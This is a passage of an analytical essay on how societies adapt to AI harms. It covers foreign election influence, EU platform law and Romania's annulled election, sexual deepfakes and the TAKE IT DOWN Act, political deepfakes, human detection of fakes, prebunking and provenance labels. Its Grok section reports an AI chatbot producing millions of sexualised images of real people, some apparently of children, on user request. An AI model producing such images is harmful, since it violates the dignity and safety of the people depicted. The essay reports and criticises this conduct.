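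A classified assessment that reached Congress in October found Russia, China and Iran still running influence efforts, but no country attempting to tamper with votes (Matishak (2026), in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). AI had made deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread just as cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry was weakening, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*. However, the two senior Democrats who described the assessment reported better access to intelligence under the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*).

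Much of what the public can now learn about these campaigns comes from companies and independent monitors. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) uses their threat reports to give a glimpse of how foreign governments are changing their tactics, but companies can stop publishing such reports at any time.

It is too early to know whether the cuts affected anyone's vote, and the Twitter study is a reason not to assume they did. The cuts matter more for OpenAI's argument, which depends on defences lasting from one system to the next. American exposure to disinformation produced defences within about two years of the shock. Political decisions then determined which survived, and the country faced cheap AI-written propaganda with weaker federal defences than it had in 2020.

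### The European law and the Romanian election

The EU set up a small team to counter Russian disinformation in 2015, after Russia's first attack on Ukraine. Its main defence is now the Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. A platform or search engine comes under the strictest rules if at least 10% of the EU's population uses it each month (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The company must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including harm to "civic discourse and electoral processes". It must also submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

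Romania's 2024 presidential election severely tested the law. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote after a surge of support on TikTok. Romanian intelligence files described a coordinated campaign involving thousands of accounts. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the result. The authorities barred Georgescu from running again, and in May 2025 Romania elected Nicușor Dan, a pro-European centrist.

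Annulling an election is about the most drastic remedy a democracy has. More than nine million people had voted, and no one has shown how many of them the TikTok campaign influenced. US Vice President JD Vance said the court had acted on flimsy evidence. Reporters at the Romanian outlet Snoop found that money from the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had funded one of the campaigns that helped Georgescu, so Russia's share of the responsibility remains in dispute.

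The Commission opened a case against TikTok that December. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) shows that the Commission was still asking the company for evidence 22 months later. TikTok reported removing six covert networks aimed at Romanians during 2024, but such counts reveal little about the outcome. The Digital Services Act had applied to TikTok for 15 months before the vote, but it did not stop the campaign or lead to a ruling on it before the rerun.

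Enforcement has since become more active, but mostly on other subjects. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X for breaching transparency rules. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for complying (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026), and within days it fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million for failing to police unsafe and illegal goods (Chávarri, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, identifies children's safety and addictive design as the main themes of this year's enforcement (Sarah K, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, 2026). In November, the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because of the "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over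 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). These decisions may make platforms less useful to propagandists, but none of them included a finding about an election.

A preliminary finding against Meta on 3 December 2026 gives more reason to doubt that exposure leads to learning. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram that users in the EU saw billions of times. Some used AI-made images of public figures to promote investments. According to the Commission, Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. If it is right, four years of exposure and compulsory reporting did not get the company to fix a problem it knew about.

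The European defences have lasted longer partly because they rest on a law that binds all 27 member states and that no single election can repeal. American politics may still affect them, however. The US government has joined Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine on X, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Finland and Taiwan rely less on regulators. Finnish schools teach source-checking in many subjects. This policy has outlasted several governments, perhaps because it doesn't require anyone to take down a politician's post. Finland often comes first in a European index of media literacy, but the index combines measures such as press freedom, school results and trust, and doesn't measure whether Finns believe fewer falsehoods. In Taiwan, volunteers run Cofacts, a service that lets people forward suspicious messages to a chatbot and receive replies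 written by other users. A government can't close Cofacts by cutting a department's budget, but the service depends on volunteers continuing to give their time.

The EU has at least been able to apply the Digital Services Act to a newer technology without writing a new law. Peers notes that in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, which obliges OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections. The EU wrote the law mainly for social media and online marketplaces, and adopted it in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. It took almost four years to apply the law's strictest rules to ChatGPT.

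## Sexual deepfakes from 2017 to 2026

Sexual deepfakes show real people naked or in sexual acts without their consent. Unlike political falsehoods, they have hardly any defenders in politics. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against them by 409 votes to 2. By then people had been making them for more than seven years, and the bill gave platforms another year to comply.

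### From Reddit to the first state laws

In late 2017 an anonymous user of the discussion site Reddit, called "deepfakes", posted pornographic videos in which the faces of famous actresses replaced those of the performers. Within weeks, someone had turned the method into a program for people with no technical skill. Reddit closed the forum where the videos were shared in February 2018, and they moved to specialised websites. No company had released the tool as part of a plan, so these early years are evidence only about whether exposure leads to defences, not about whether a developer's release strategy works.

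Exposure revealed the harm quickly. In 2019 the deepfake-detection company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice as many as seven months earlier. About 96% were pornographic, and those showed only women. Four websites specialising in deepfake pornography had drawn 134 million views. Deeptrace had a commercial interest in the subject and couldn't count privately shared videos, but its report left little doubt that people mainly used the technology for pornography. Public debate at the time, however, was mostly about fake videos of politicians.

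An app called DeepNude, which turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude, appeared in June 2019. Its maker withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but copies kept circulating.

Virginia extended its law on "revenge porn" to faked images in July 2019, and California gave victims a right to sue that autumn. These laws helped only victims who could identify the person responsible. Suing the website was usually hopeless because Section 230, a federal law, protects sites from most liability for what their users post. In 2022 Congress created a federal right to sue over intimate images, but it is unsettled whether that right covers deepfakes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

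### The leak of Stable Diffusion

In August 2022, Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the London company Stability AI and its partners, made such images much easier to produce because it could turn a written description into a picture on a home computer. Stability AI had begun with a staged release, first offering the model through a hosted service where it could block requests. The model's weights leaked twelve days after hosted access began. The company had already planned to publish them and did so that month, so the leak brought general access forward by days at most. The staged release was much shorter than GPT-2's, which had lasted nine months.

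OpenAI had handled the same risk differently that April, when it gave a limited group access to its image generator DALL-E 2. Without waiting for many people to be harmed, it had already removed the most explicit pictures from the training data and taken steps to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people.

Stability AI also learned from the first version of Stable Diffusion, and filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, which came out in November 2022. Many users complained, but they could keep using the older version, so the filtering affected only people who chose to upgrade.

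In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported that it had found 20,254 AI-made images on a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. Most of those 2,978 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs. Offenders preferred open-weight models, especially Stable Diffusion. That December, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 known images of child abuse in a public dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion.

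Adults were targets too. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% depicted women. Six years earlier, Deeptrace had found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic. The two figures measure different things, but neither is evidence that the pattern of abuse had changed.

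### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The push for a federal law grew out of reports in October 2023 of students using "nudify" tools on photos of their classmates. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) describes how two victims' families called for federal action at a hearing in June 2024. One victim, Elliston Berry, was 14 when a classmate made explicit images of her, according to Peter Beck of the newsletter Court Watch. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act, First Lady Melania Trump championed it, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

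The Act's criminal provisions took effect immediately. Publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult carries up to two years in prison if the person did not consent, the image is not a matter of public concern, and the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. For images of minors, the maximum is three years. Threatening to publish a deepfake is also a crime.

The other part requires social networks, image-sharing sites and similar platforms to remove intimate images on request. These duties began on 19 May 2026 and work as follows:

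1. The person in the image, or a representative, sends the platform a signed request. It must say where the image is, state a good-faith belief that its publication was not consensual, and give contact details.
2. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at most.
3. In the same 48 hours, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies.

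The FTC (2026), which enforces these duties, can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

The Act has several gaps. It punishes people who publish or threaten to publish an image but not those who only make one, and it does not ban the tools. It excludes email. It does not define "publish", so a court might decide that sending an image to one person in a direct message doesn't count. The duty to remove copies covers only identical ones. Nobody yet knows what counts as "reasonable efforts" to find them, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick.

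The removal duties might not apply to deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service points out that the criminal part of the Act mentions both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". A court could conclude that Congress left forgeries out on purpose. But the removal part probably does cover them, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The FTC reads it that way, though a platform facing a large penalty would have a strong incentive to argue otherwise.

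### The free-speech objection

Miers, a law professor, accepts that these images do serious harm, mainly to women, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Miers worries more about the Act's removal duties than its criminal provisions. A platform that ignores a valid request risks a penalty, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. If a moderator thinks there is a 1% chance that a request is valid, ignoring it has an expected cost of up to $531, while deleting the post costs the platform almost nothing. With thousands of requests and 48 hours to decide, most platforms will delete the posts.

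People could exploit the removal duties to take down lawful pornography, news photographs or satire. The crimes involving adults have an exception for matters of public concern, but the removal duties don't. Unlike US copyright law, the Act doesn't penalise false requests. It also gives the person who posted the image no formal way to contest its removal. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was. He may have been joking, but critics took the remark as a sign of how politicians could use the law.

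These objections are reasons to change the removal procedure, but not to leave victims without one. Congress could penalize knowingly false requests and allow appeals after removal without making victims wait longer. No one knows how much lawful material platforms have removed under the Act, and platforms have little reason to count it.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

The platforms had almost five months left in their year to prepare when Elon Musk's company xAI gave users of X, the social network he also owns, a new way to make sexual images. xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers requests in public posts on X. According to Newswav, on 29 December 2025 X offered users a feature that let them alter real photos, including by removing people's clothes. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* dates the flood of sexualized images to 31 December,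 after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over the next 11 days. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and 101 of those as likely to show children. Scaling up to all the images gives about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at 190 sexualised images a minute, with one every 41 seconds appearing to show a child.

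Random sampling error barely affects the total. It matters more for the children's figure, which is based on 101 images and could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" is a bigger problem. It included people in swimwear or underwear, and CCDH did not look at the prompts, so the total is not a count of victims, because it includes invented people and pictures that users made of themselves as well as altered photos of real women. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of its image posts. Even if only 5% of those showed a real woman who had not consented, that would be 90,000 images in under two weeks.

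The public response was fast. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, recorded most of these dates:

| January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | Paris prosecutors confirm that they will investigate |
| 3 | India's IT ministry sends X a formal notice and asks for a report on its corrective measures |
| 5 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demands an explanation from X |
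| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep all documents about Grok until the end of the year |
| 9 | xAI limits the editing of existing images to paying users (The Decoder dates this to 8 January) |
| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok, the first country to do so |
| 11 | Malaysia restricts access to Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation; a Brazilian consumer institute asks the government to suspend Grok |
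| 13 | Malaysia announces legal action against X and xAI |
| 14 | X says Grok will no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing; California's governor calls for an investigation |
| 15 | Canada's privacy commissioner extends an investigation of X to xAI |

Australia's online safety regulator was investigating as well. No federal regulator in the United States had acted by 16 January. Cruz called the images "a clear violation of my legislation", but the removal duties were not yet in force. Many of the images may also have fallen outside the Act, because its definition covers nudity and sexual acts but not images edited to show a woman in a bikini.

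The 9 January restriction mostly turned the abuse into a paid feature, as Engadget observed. The 14 January restriction applied to X, but the separate Grok app reportedly kept undressing people in images. Apple and Google left the app in their stores despite their own rules against such apps and an open letter from 28 advocacy groups. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children that CCDH found in its sample were still accessible on X.

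xAI could have learned about this risk without releasing anything. Eight years of evidence showed what people would do with such a feature, and a tester could have confirmed in minutes that Grok would comply. The release produced outrage, which did move governments, but very little new knowledge.

### Enforcement since May 2026

US authorities have mostly used the Act against individuals and specialised websites. The first person convicted under it was an Ohio man who had harassed at least six women, including former girlfriends, with real and AI-made sexual images. Beck reports that he had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used more than 100 AI models on the web. If one developer had refused him, he could have tried many others.

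In May 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against two more men. Prosecutors say one man's page of deepfakes had drawn at least 2.1 million views. They accuse the other, aged 20, of publishing about 113 albums depicting at least 50 women, with some images based on yearbook graduation photos. In June U.S. authorities seized two web domains that had hosted hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. According to the department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, this was the first domain seizure under the Act. Italian police had alerted the Americans to the website, and French police arrested a man in Nice.

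The FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, shortly before the removal duties took effect. It opened a complaints website on the day the duties took effect, and the next day it warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools. Because the Act does not ban such tools, the FTC based its warning on the companies' apparent failure to give victims a way to request removal. A nudify company could presumably comply by adding a working complaints form and continue selling its product.

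The FTC was still asking the public for complaints in late September (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It seems not to have sued any platform under the Act so far. This could mean the large platforms are complying, or that investigations take longer than six months. Outsiders can't tell which without figures on requests and removals.

### Banning the tools

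Removal on request can't keep up with a tool like Grok. At its average rate during those 11 days, Grok would have produced almost 550,000 more sexualised images in the 48 hours a platform has to delete one. The European Union has therefore restricted the tools themselves. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, supply or use an AI system in the EU to make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), also covers video and audio. A parallel ban covers material showing child sexual abuse.

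Companies that break the EU bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the first day the bans applied, the Commission asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services. App stores are often the main route to these apps. The Commission is still consulting on guidelines for applying the bans, and it is somewhat unclear whether the term "intimate parts" covers bikini images.

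The ban is also the best evidence in this case that public exposure can speed up a defence. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* reports that it came through the "omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's AI Act on which the Irish politician Michael McNamara led the European Parliament's work. The Commission's original proposal, in November 2025, did not include the ban. Legislators added it after the Grok episode, and it applied within a year. But it can do little about people who already have an open-weight model at home, because they don't need an app store or search engine to get the tool.

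In the United States, Minnesota passed a similar ban, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), who founded the technology blog Techdirt and has no sympathy for nudify apps or for Musk, thinks xAI is right and that the law covers far too much lawful expression. He also reports that people are suing xAI, saying it should be liable for Grok's images, and that xAI has sued a user for misusing Grok.

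### Eight and a half years, or two weeks

US platforms came under enforceable duties about eight and a half years after the first deepfakes appeared on Reddit. Grok's new feature was first restricted 11 days after its release, and editing images of real people was restricted after 16 days. None of these figures is a complete adaptation lag, because there is still no good measurement of how much the platform duties or Grok's restrictions have reduced the abuse. The true lag for sexual deepfakes is at least nine years and still growing.

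Grok's restrictions came quickly because one man's companies controlled both the image generator and the platform that displayed the results, so they could change the product in an afternoon. The images were public, so journalists could count them, and by 2026 several countries had regulators with the power to fine X or block it. In 2018 there was no such company to pressure. The software was on thousands of private computers, and the websites were often anonymous and made money from the videos.

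Grok's restrictions were not adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues define it, because they limited the capability itself. The eight-and-a-half-year figure describes society's adaptation. A developer that can switch off a feature in two weeks could also have left it off from the start, but nobody can disable the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded.

The other reason for the long delay is that most women in sexual deepfakes were never customers of the company that made the tool or the site that showed the result. An email provider that let spam through lost customers, but the paying users of these companies were often the abusers. The singer Taylor Swift's fame helped her a little. When sexual deepfakes of her spread on X in January 2024, the company temporarily blocked searches for her name. Other victims had to persuade the police to act, one case at a time. In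 Ohio, one victim's coworker started receiving the images three months after the police had charged a man and a court had issued a protection order.

Schoolgirls and their families eventually got a law passed by describing in public what had happened to them. But under the law, victims still have to find each image and sign a request to get it removed. If classmates or colleagues share an image in a private chat, the victim may never know there is anything to report.

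## Political deepfakes and the public's ability to recognise fakes

Political deepfakes do most of their harm when voters believe they are real, whereas sexual deepfakes harm the women they depict even if every viewer knows they are fake. Voters could therefore protect themselves from political deepfakes by learning to recognise fakes. If exposure to AI teaches the public anything useful, the effect should be visible in elections.

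### What happened in the elections

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, a recording spread on social media in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Šimečka and the journalist both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. Slovak law restricts campaigning in the last 48 hours before an election, which made it harder to reply. Šimečka's party lost by five percentage points. The polls had been close, and nobody measured how many voters heard the recording or believed it, though some commentators called this the first election decided by a deepfake.

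The following January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received the robocall in which Joe Biden's cloned voice urged them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. A magician from New Orleans had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact. The political consultant who commissioned it claimed to be raising the alarm about AI, Michigan Public reported. The FCC fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Biden won the primary easily.

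That same month, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. The effects seen in the rest of 2024 were much milder than this warning suggested. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, counted 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. It found almost no evidence that AI had affected the results, as VICE reported.

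In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case from 2024 that the magazine Wired had recorded worldwide and found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. One candidate in California, for example, had laryngitis and openly used a voice clone to read out typed messages. They estimated that similar content made without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. Simple edits, such as slowing down a video of Kamala Harris to make her seem to slur her words, were far more common than AI-made fakes. One American fact-checking project found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-made ones.

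AI was much more prominent in the 2026 US midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that researchers had found 33 political adverts made or enhanced with AI by May and 164 by early September. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) puts the count at 220 by mid-October. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that this spending was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 in 2024. These figures cover any advert known to use AI, including cartoons that nobody would mistake for real footage, so they don't measure deception.

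The headline of Javaid (2026) is *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

### Why the effects were small

One possible reason is that campaigners had adapted, even though voters probably had not by 2024, when cheap voice cloning had been public for only a year. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, to limit the legal and reputational risks. Those risks came mostly from laws and a press that predated the technology. The New Hampshire robocall, for instance, broke rules that regulators had been enforcing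 for years.

This restraint has weakened with exposure to AI. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns were still wary of using AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and public. Since then, the Trump administration's regular use of AI images has made the practice seem more normal. If exposure had taught campaigners to behave better, their restraint should have grown.

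Another possibility is that the forecasts overestimated the threat. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that false stories succeed mainly with people who already agree with them, and that these people don't need the stories to be well produced. AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce, but it doesn't make an opponent's supporters want them. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* adds that voters in a campaign already receive more messages than they can take in, so one more makes little difference. Political advertising of any kind has little effect. In a 2018 review of field experiments, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman put the average persuasive effect of campaign contact in American general elections at about zero.

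Poor measurement could also hide an effect. The Alan Turing Institute counted viral cases, which leaves out fakes that circulate in private chats. Wired's list had 78 entries, while a similar German Marshall Fund list that began a few months earlier had 133. The midterm results can't show whether deepfakes had an effect either, because Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the AI adverts and Republicans lost up and down the ballot for many reasons. Without the deepfakes, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if the deepfakes annoyed people.

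The evidence best fits the view that the threat was overestimated, because that explains why crude fakes did about as well as sophisticated ones. If the threat was overestimated, an election with little disruption from deepfakes is poor evidence that the public was prepared. Recognising fakes may also matter less as AI gets better at writing honest-looking arguments, which can change beliefs without a fake video. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing at changing beliefs.

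### Recognition and distrust

Voters who reject more fakes may have learned to recognise them, or may only have become more suspicious of videos in general. Those who have learned to recognise fakes still believe real videos, while those who are more suspicious reject more real videos too. Many studies confuse the two, and an experiment that shows people only fakes can't distinguish them.

Psychologists separate them with two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of fakes that a person calls fake. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of real items that the person calls fake. The sensitivity measure d′ ("d-prime") combines them:

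d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and therefore a d′ of zero. So does a cynic who calls 99% of real items and 99% of fake ones fake. A tendency to favour one answer is called response bias.

Suppose a viewer catches 80% of fakes and wrongly rejects 20% of real videos, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68. After a warning about deepfakes, the viewer catches 90% but rejects 40% of real videos. The warning seems to have worked, yet d′ has fallen to 1.28 + 0.25, or 1.53. The cost is greater still in everyday life, where most videos are real. The table applies these rates to 1,000 videos, of which 10 are fake, and adds a viewer who has really learned something:

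| Viewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Fakes caught (of 10) | Real videos rejected (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 8 | 198 |
| More suspicious | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | 9 | 396 |
| More skilled | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | 9 | 198 |

The suspicious viewer catches one more fake and rejects 198 more real videos.

### How well people detect fakes

A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 62%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. If mistakes fell equally on fakes and real items, that average would correspond to a d′ (a measure of the ability to tell the two apart, where 0 is chance) of only about 0.28. People did best with audio (62%) and worst with text (52%). Feedback, help from a detector and similar aids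 raised accuracy to about 65%.

Later work on faces has found much the same. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine earlier studies of photorealistic fake faces and concludes that untrained people were often close to chance. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), people judged faces correctly about 62% of the time, and neither seeing examples beforehand nor being told which flaws to look for made a significant difference. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) describes a study of political deepfakes in which people did only slightly better than chance, even when researchers warned them or gave them an incentive.

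Some video results are better. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people correctly identified deepfakes in 282 of 390 judgments and mistook real videos for fakes in 82 of 390. This gives a d′ of about 1.40, far above the 0 expected from guessing. But participants were just as confident about deepfakes as about real videos, despite being less accurate on them, so they had no reliable sense of when to check.

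The rise from 55% to 76% is not evidence that people learned to recognise fakes, because the studies used different fakes and people score higher on easy ones. Steady scores over several years would also be ambiguous, since people and fakes might be improving at the same rate. A proper test would show the same fakes to comparable groups in different years, and nobody seems to have run one.

For text, researchers have at least compared successive systems. In 2021, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues asked untrained readers to distinguish human writing from machine writing. The readers were right 58% of the time with GPT-2 but 50% with GPT-3, which is no better than guessing. Whatever skill they had with the older model helped them very little with the newer one. Three kinds of brief training raised the GPT-3 figure to 55% at most.

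The strongest evidence that people can learn to recognise fakes comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The researchers hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI-written and to explain each decision in a paragraph. The majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing was wrong on only 1 of the 300 articles. This beat most of the commercial and open-source detectors tested, even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI text or tried to make it sound human. None of the five had received special training or feedback. Annotators who seldom used such models did little better than chance.

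This is the kind of learning that OpenAI describes. Daily use of a public product had apparently taught these people a skill without a course, and the skill worked on text from three models, including OpenAI's o1-pro. But they were five paid annotators reading carefully, and frequent users may have been better readers to begin with, because people weren't randomly assigned to use ChatGPT for a year. The annotators also relied heavily on words that the models overused, and developers can train models to stop overusing them. Nothing similar has turned up for video or voices. Frequent users of image and voice generators might be the people to test.

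### Prebunking

Prebunking, which is modelled on vaccination, tries to teach people to recognise manipulation before they encounter it. It shows them a weakened example of a manipulative technique and explains how it works. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices, and tested them in six randomised experiments with 6,464 people. Viewers got better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones. The researchers then ran two of the videos as adverts on YouTube. Within a day, 22,632 users answered one question about a headline, and those who had seen a video identified the technique about 5 percentage points more often than those who had not.

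The effect is real and was achieved at low cost, but it is small. The YouTube test also used only headlines that contained the manipulation technique, so it couldn't show whether viewers had begun to see manipulation where there was none.

Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) raised this problem about a related method, online games in which the player acts as a producer of fake news. They reanalysed five earlier studies using hit and false-alarm rates. The games made players more likely to call any headline false, including true ones, but did not reliably improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. However, a 2025 meta-analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues applied the same kind of measure to 33 experiments with about 37,000 people and found that prebunking games and videos improved this ability without making people more suspicious in general. Some of the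 researchers behind it had helped develop prebunking, but it covers far more data than the critique. Prebunking probably does teach people something, and the critique probably holds for some of the games.

People forget what they learn. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) followed more than 11,000 participants and found that the effect of texts and videos could last about a month, while that of games seemed to fade sooner. A short reminder made the effect last longer, as in the phishing trials. A government that wanted lasting protection would have to repeat the videos before every election, and the United States has been closing the bodies that would do this.

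The release of AI systems has also contributed little to prebunking. Researchers based the videos on old propaganda techniques and tested them in experiments, which didn't require the public to have access to a deepfake generator.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

In 2019 OpenAI hoped that readers would grow more sceptical of what they found online. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested warnings about deepfakes in two experiments, giving them to some participants before showing them videos of politicians. The warnings did not make people better at spotting fakes, but made them less willing to believe real videos.

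Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person, such as a politician caught in a scandal, can dismiss a true recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend." Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals, and some then saw the politician claim that the story was misinformation. The false claim won back some support when the evidence was a written report but mostly failed when it was a video.

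The exception for video is reassuring, but it may no longer hold, because the researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a convincing video from a typed sentence. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-made, although reporters had been there. In September 2025, he dismissed as AI a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window, after his staff had treated it as genuine, and added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

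By the 2026 campaign, doubt about real footage had become a main concern for the experts in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026). No one knows how often people succeed in dismissing real footage as fake outside experiments. But as more realistic AI video reaches the public, the claim becomes more plausible each year, even to people who never see a deepfake. Better recognition of fakes would reduce this harm from public exposure to the technology, while general wariness makes it worse.

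### Provenance labels

People are poor at spotting fake videos by eye, so another approach is to record where a video came from. Under C2PA, a standard that Adobe, Microsoft and others have backed since 2021, a camera or AI generator attaches a digitally signed record of how it made the file. Editing programs can add their own signed entries.

Like call authentication, the approach works only if everyone along the route cooperates. Copying a video by screenshot removes the record, and many platforms strip it from uploaded files. In October 2025, the Washington Post posted a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told users that it wasn't real, in a description they had to open. Some developers also add an invisible watermark to the pixels, which survives copying better, but someone with an open-weight model can leave it out.

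A valid signature shows which device or program made a file, but not that the scene was honest. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user found a way to make it sign an image it had not taken. While most genuine footage is unsigned, a missing signature is not evidence of a fake. Signatures are therefore more useful for defending a true recording than for exposing a false one. A news agency that films a politician with a signing camera can use the signature to answer a claim that the footage is AI-generated, but a waiter who films the same politician on an old phone has no signature to offer.

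Governments have begun to require labels and provenance records. China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act began to apply in August 2026. They require people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, and developers to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it, with extra time for systems already on the market. California will require large platforms to show users any provenance record attached to a file from 2027, and makers of cameras and phones to offer such records from 2028.

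The United States has no federal rule on AI in political adverts, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026). Many states have their own rules, with patchy results. In September the Wesleyan Media Project found that 69% of the AI adverts it had identified had no AI disclaimer, and that these adverts accounted for 78% of the spending. The October figure was more than 70% of videos, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher, because the Wesleyan researchers found some of their adverts by searching for disclaimers.

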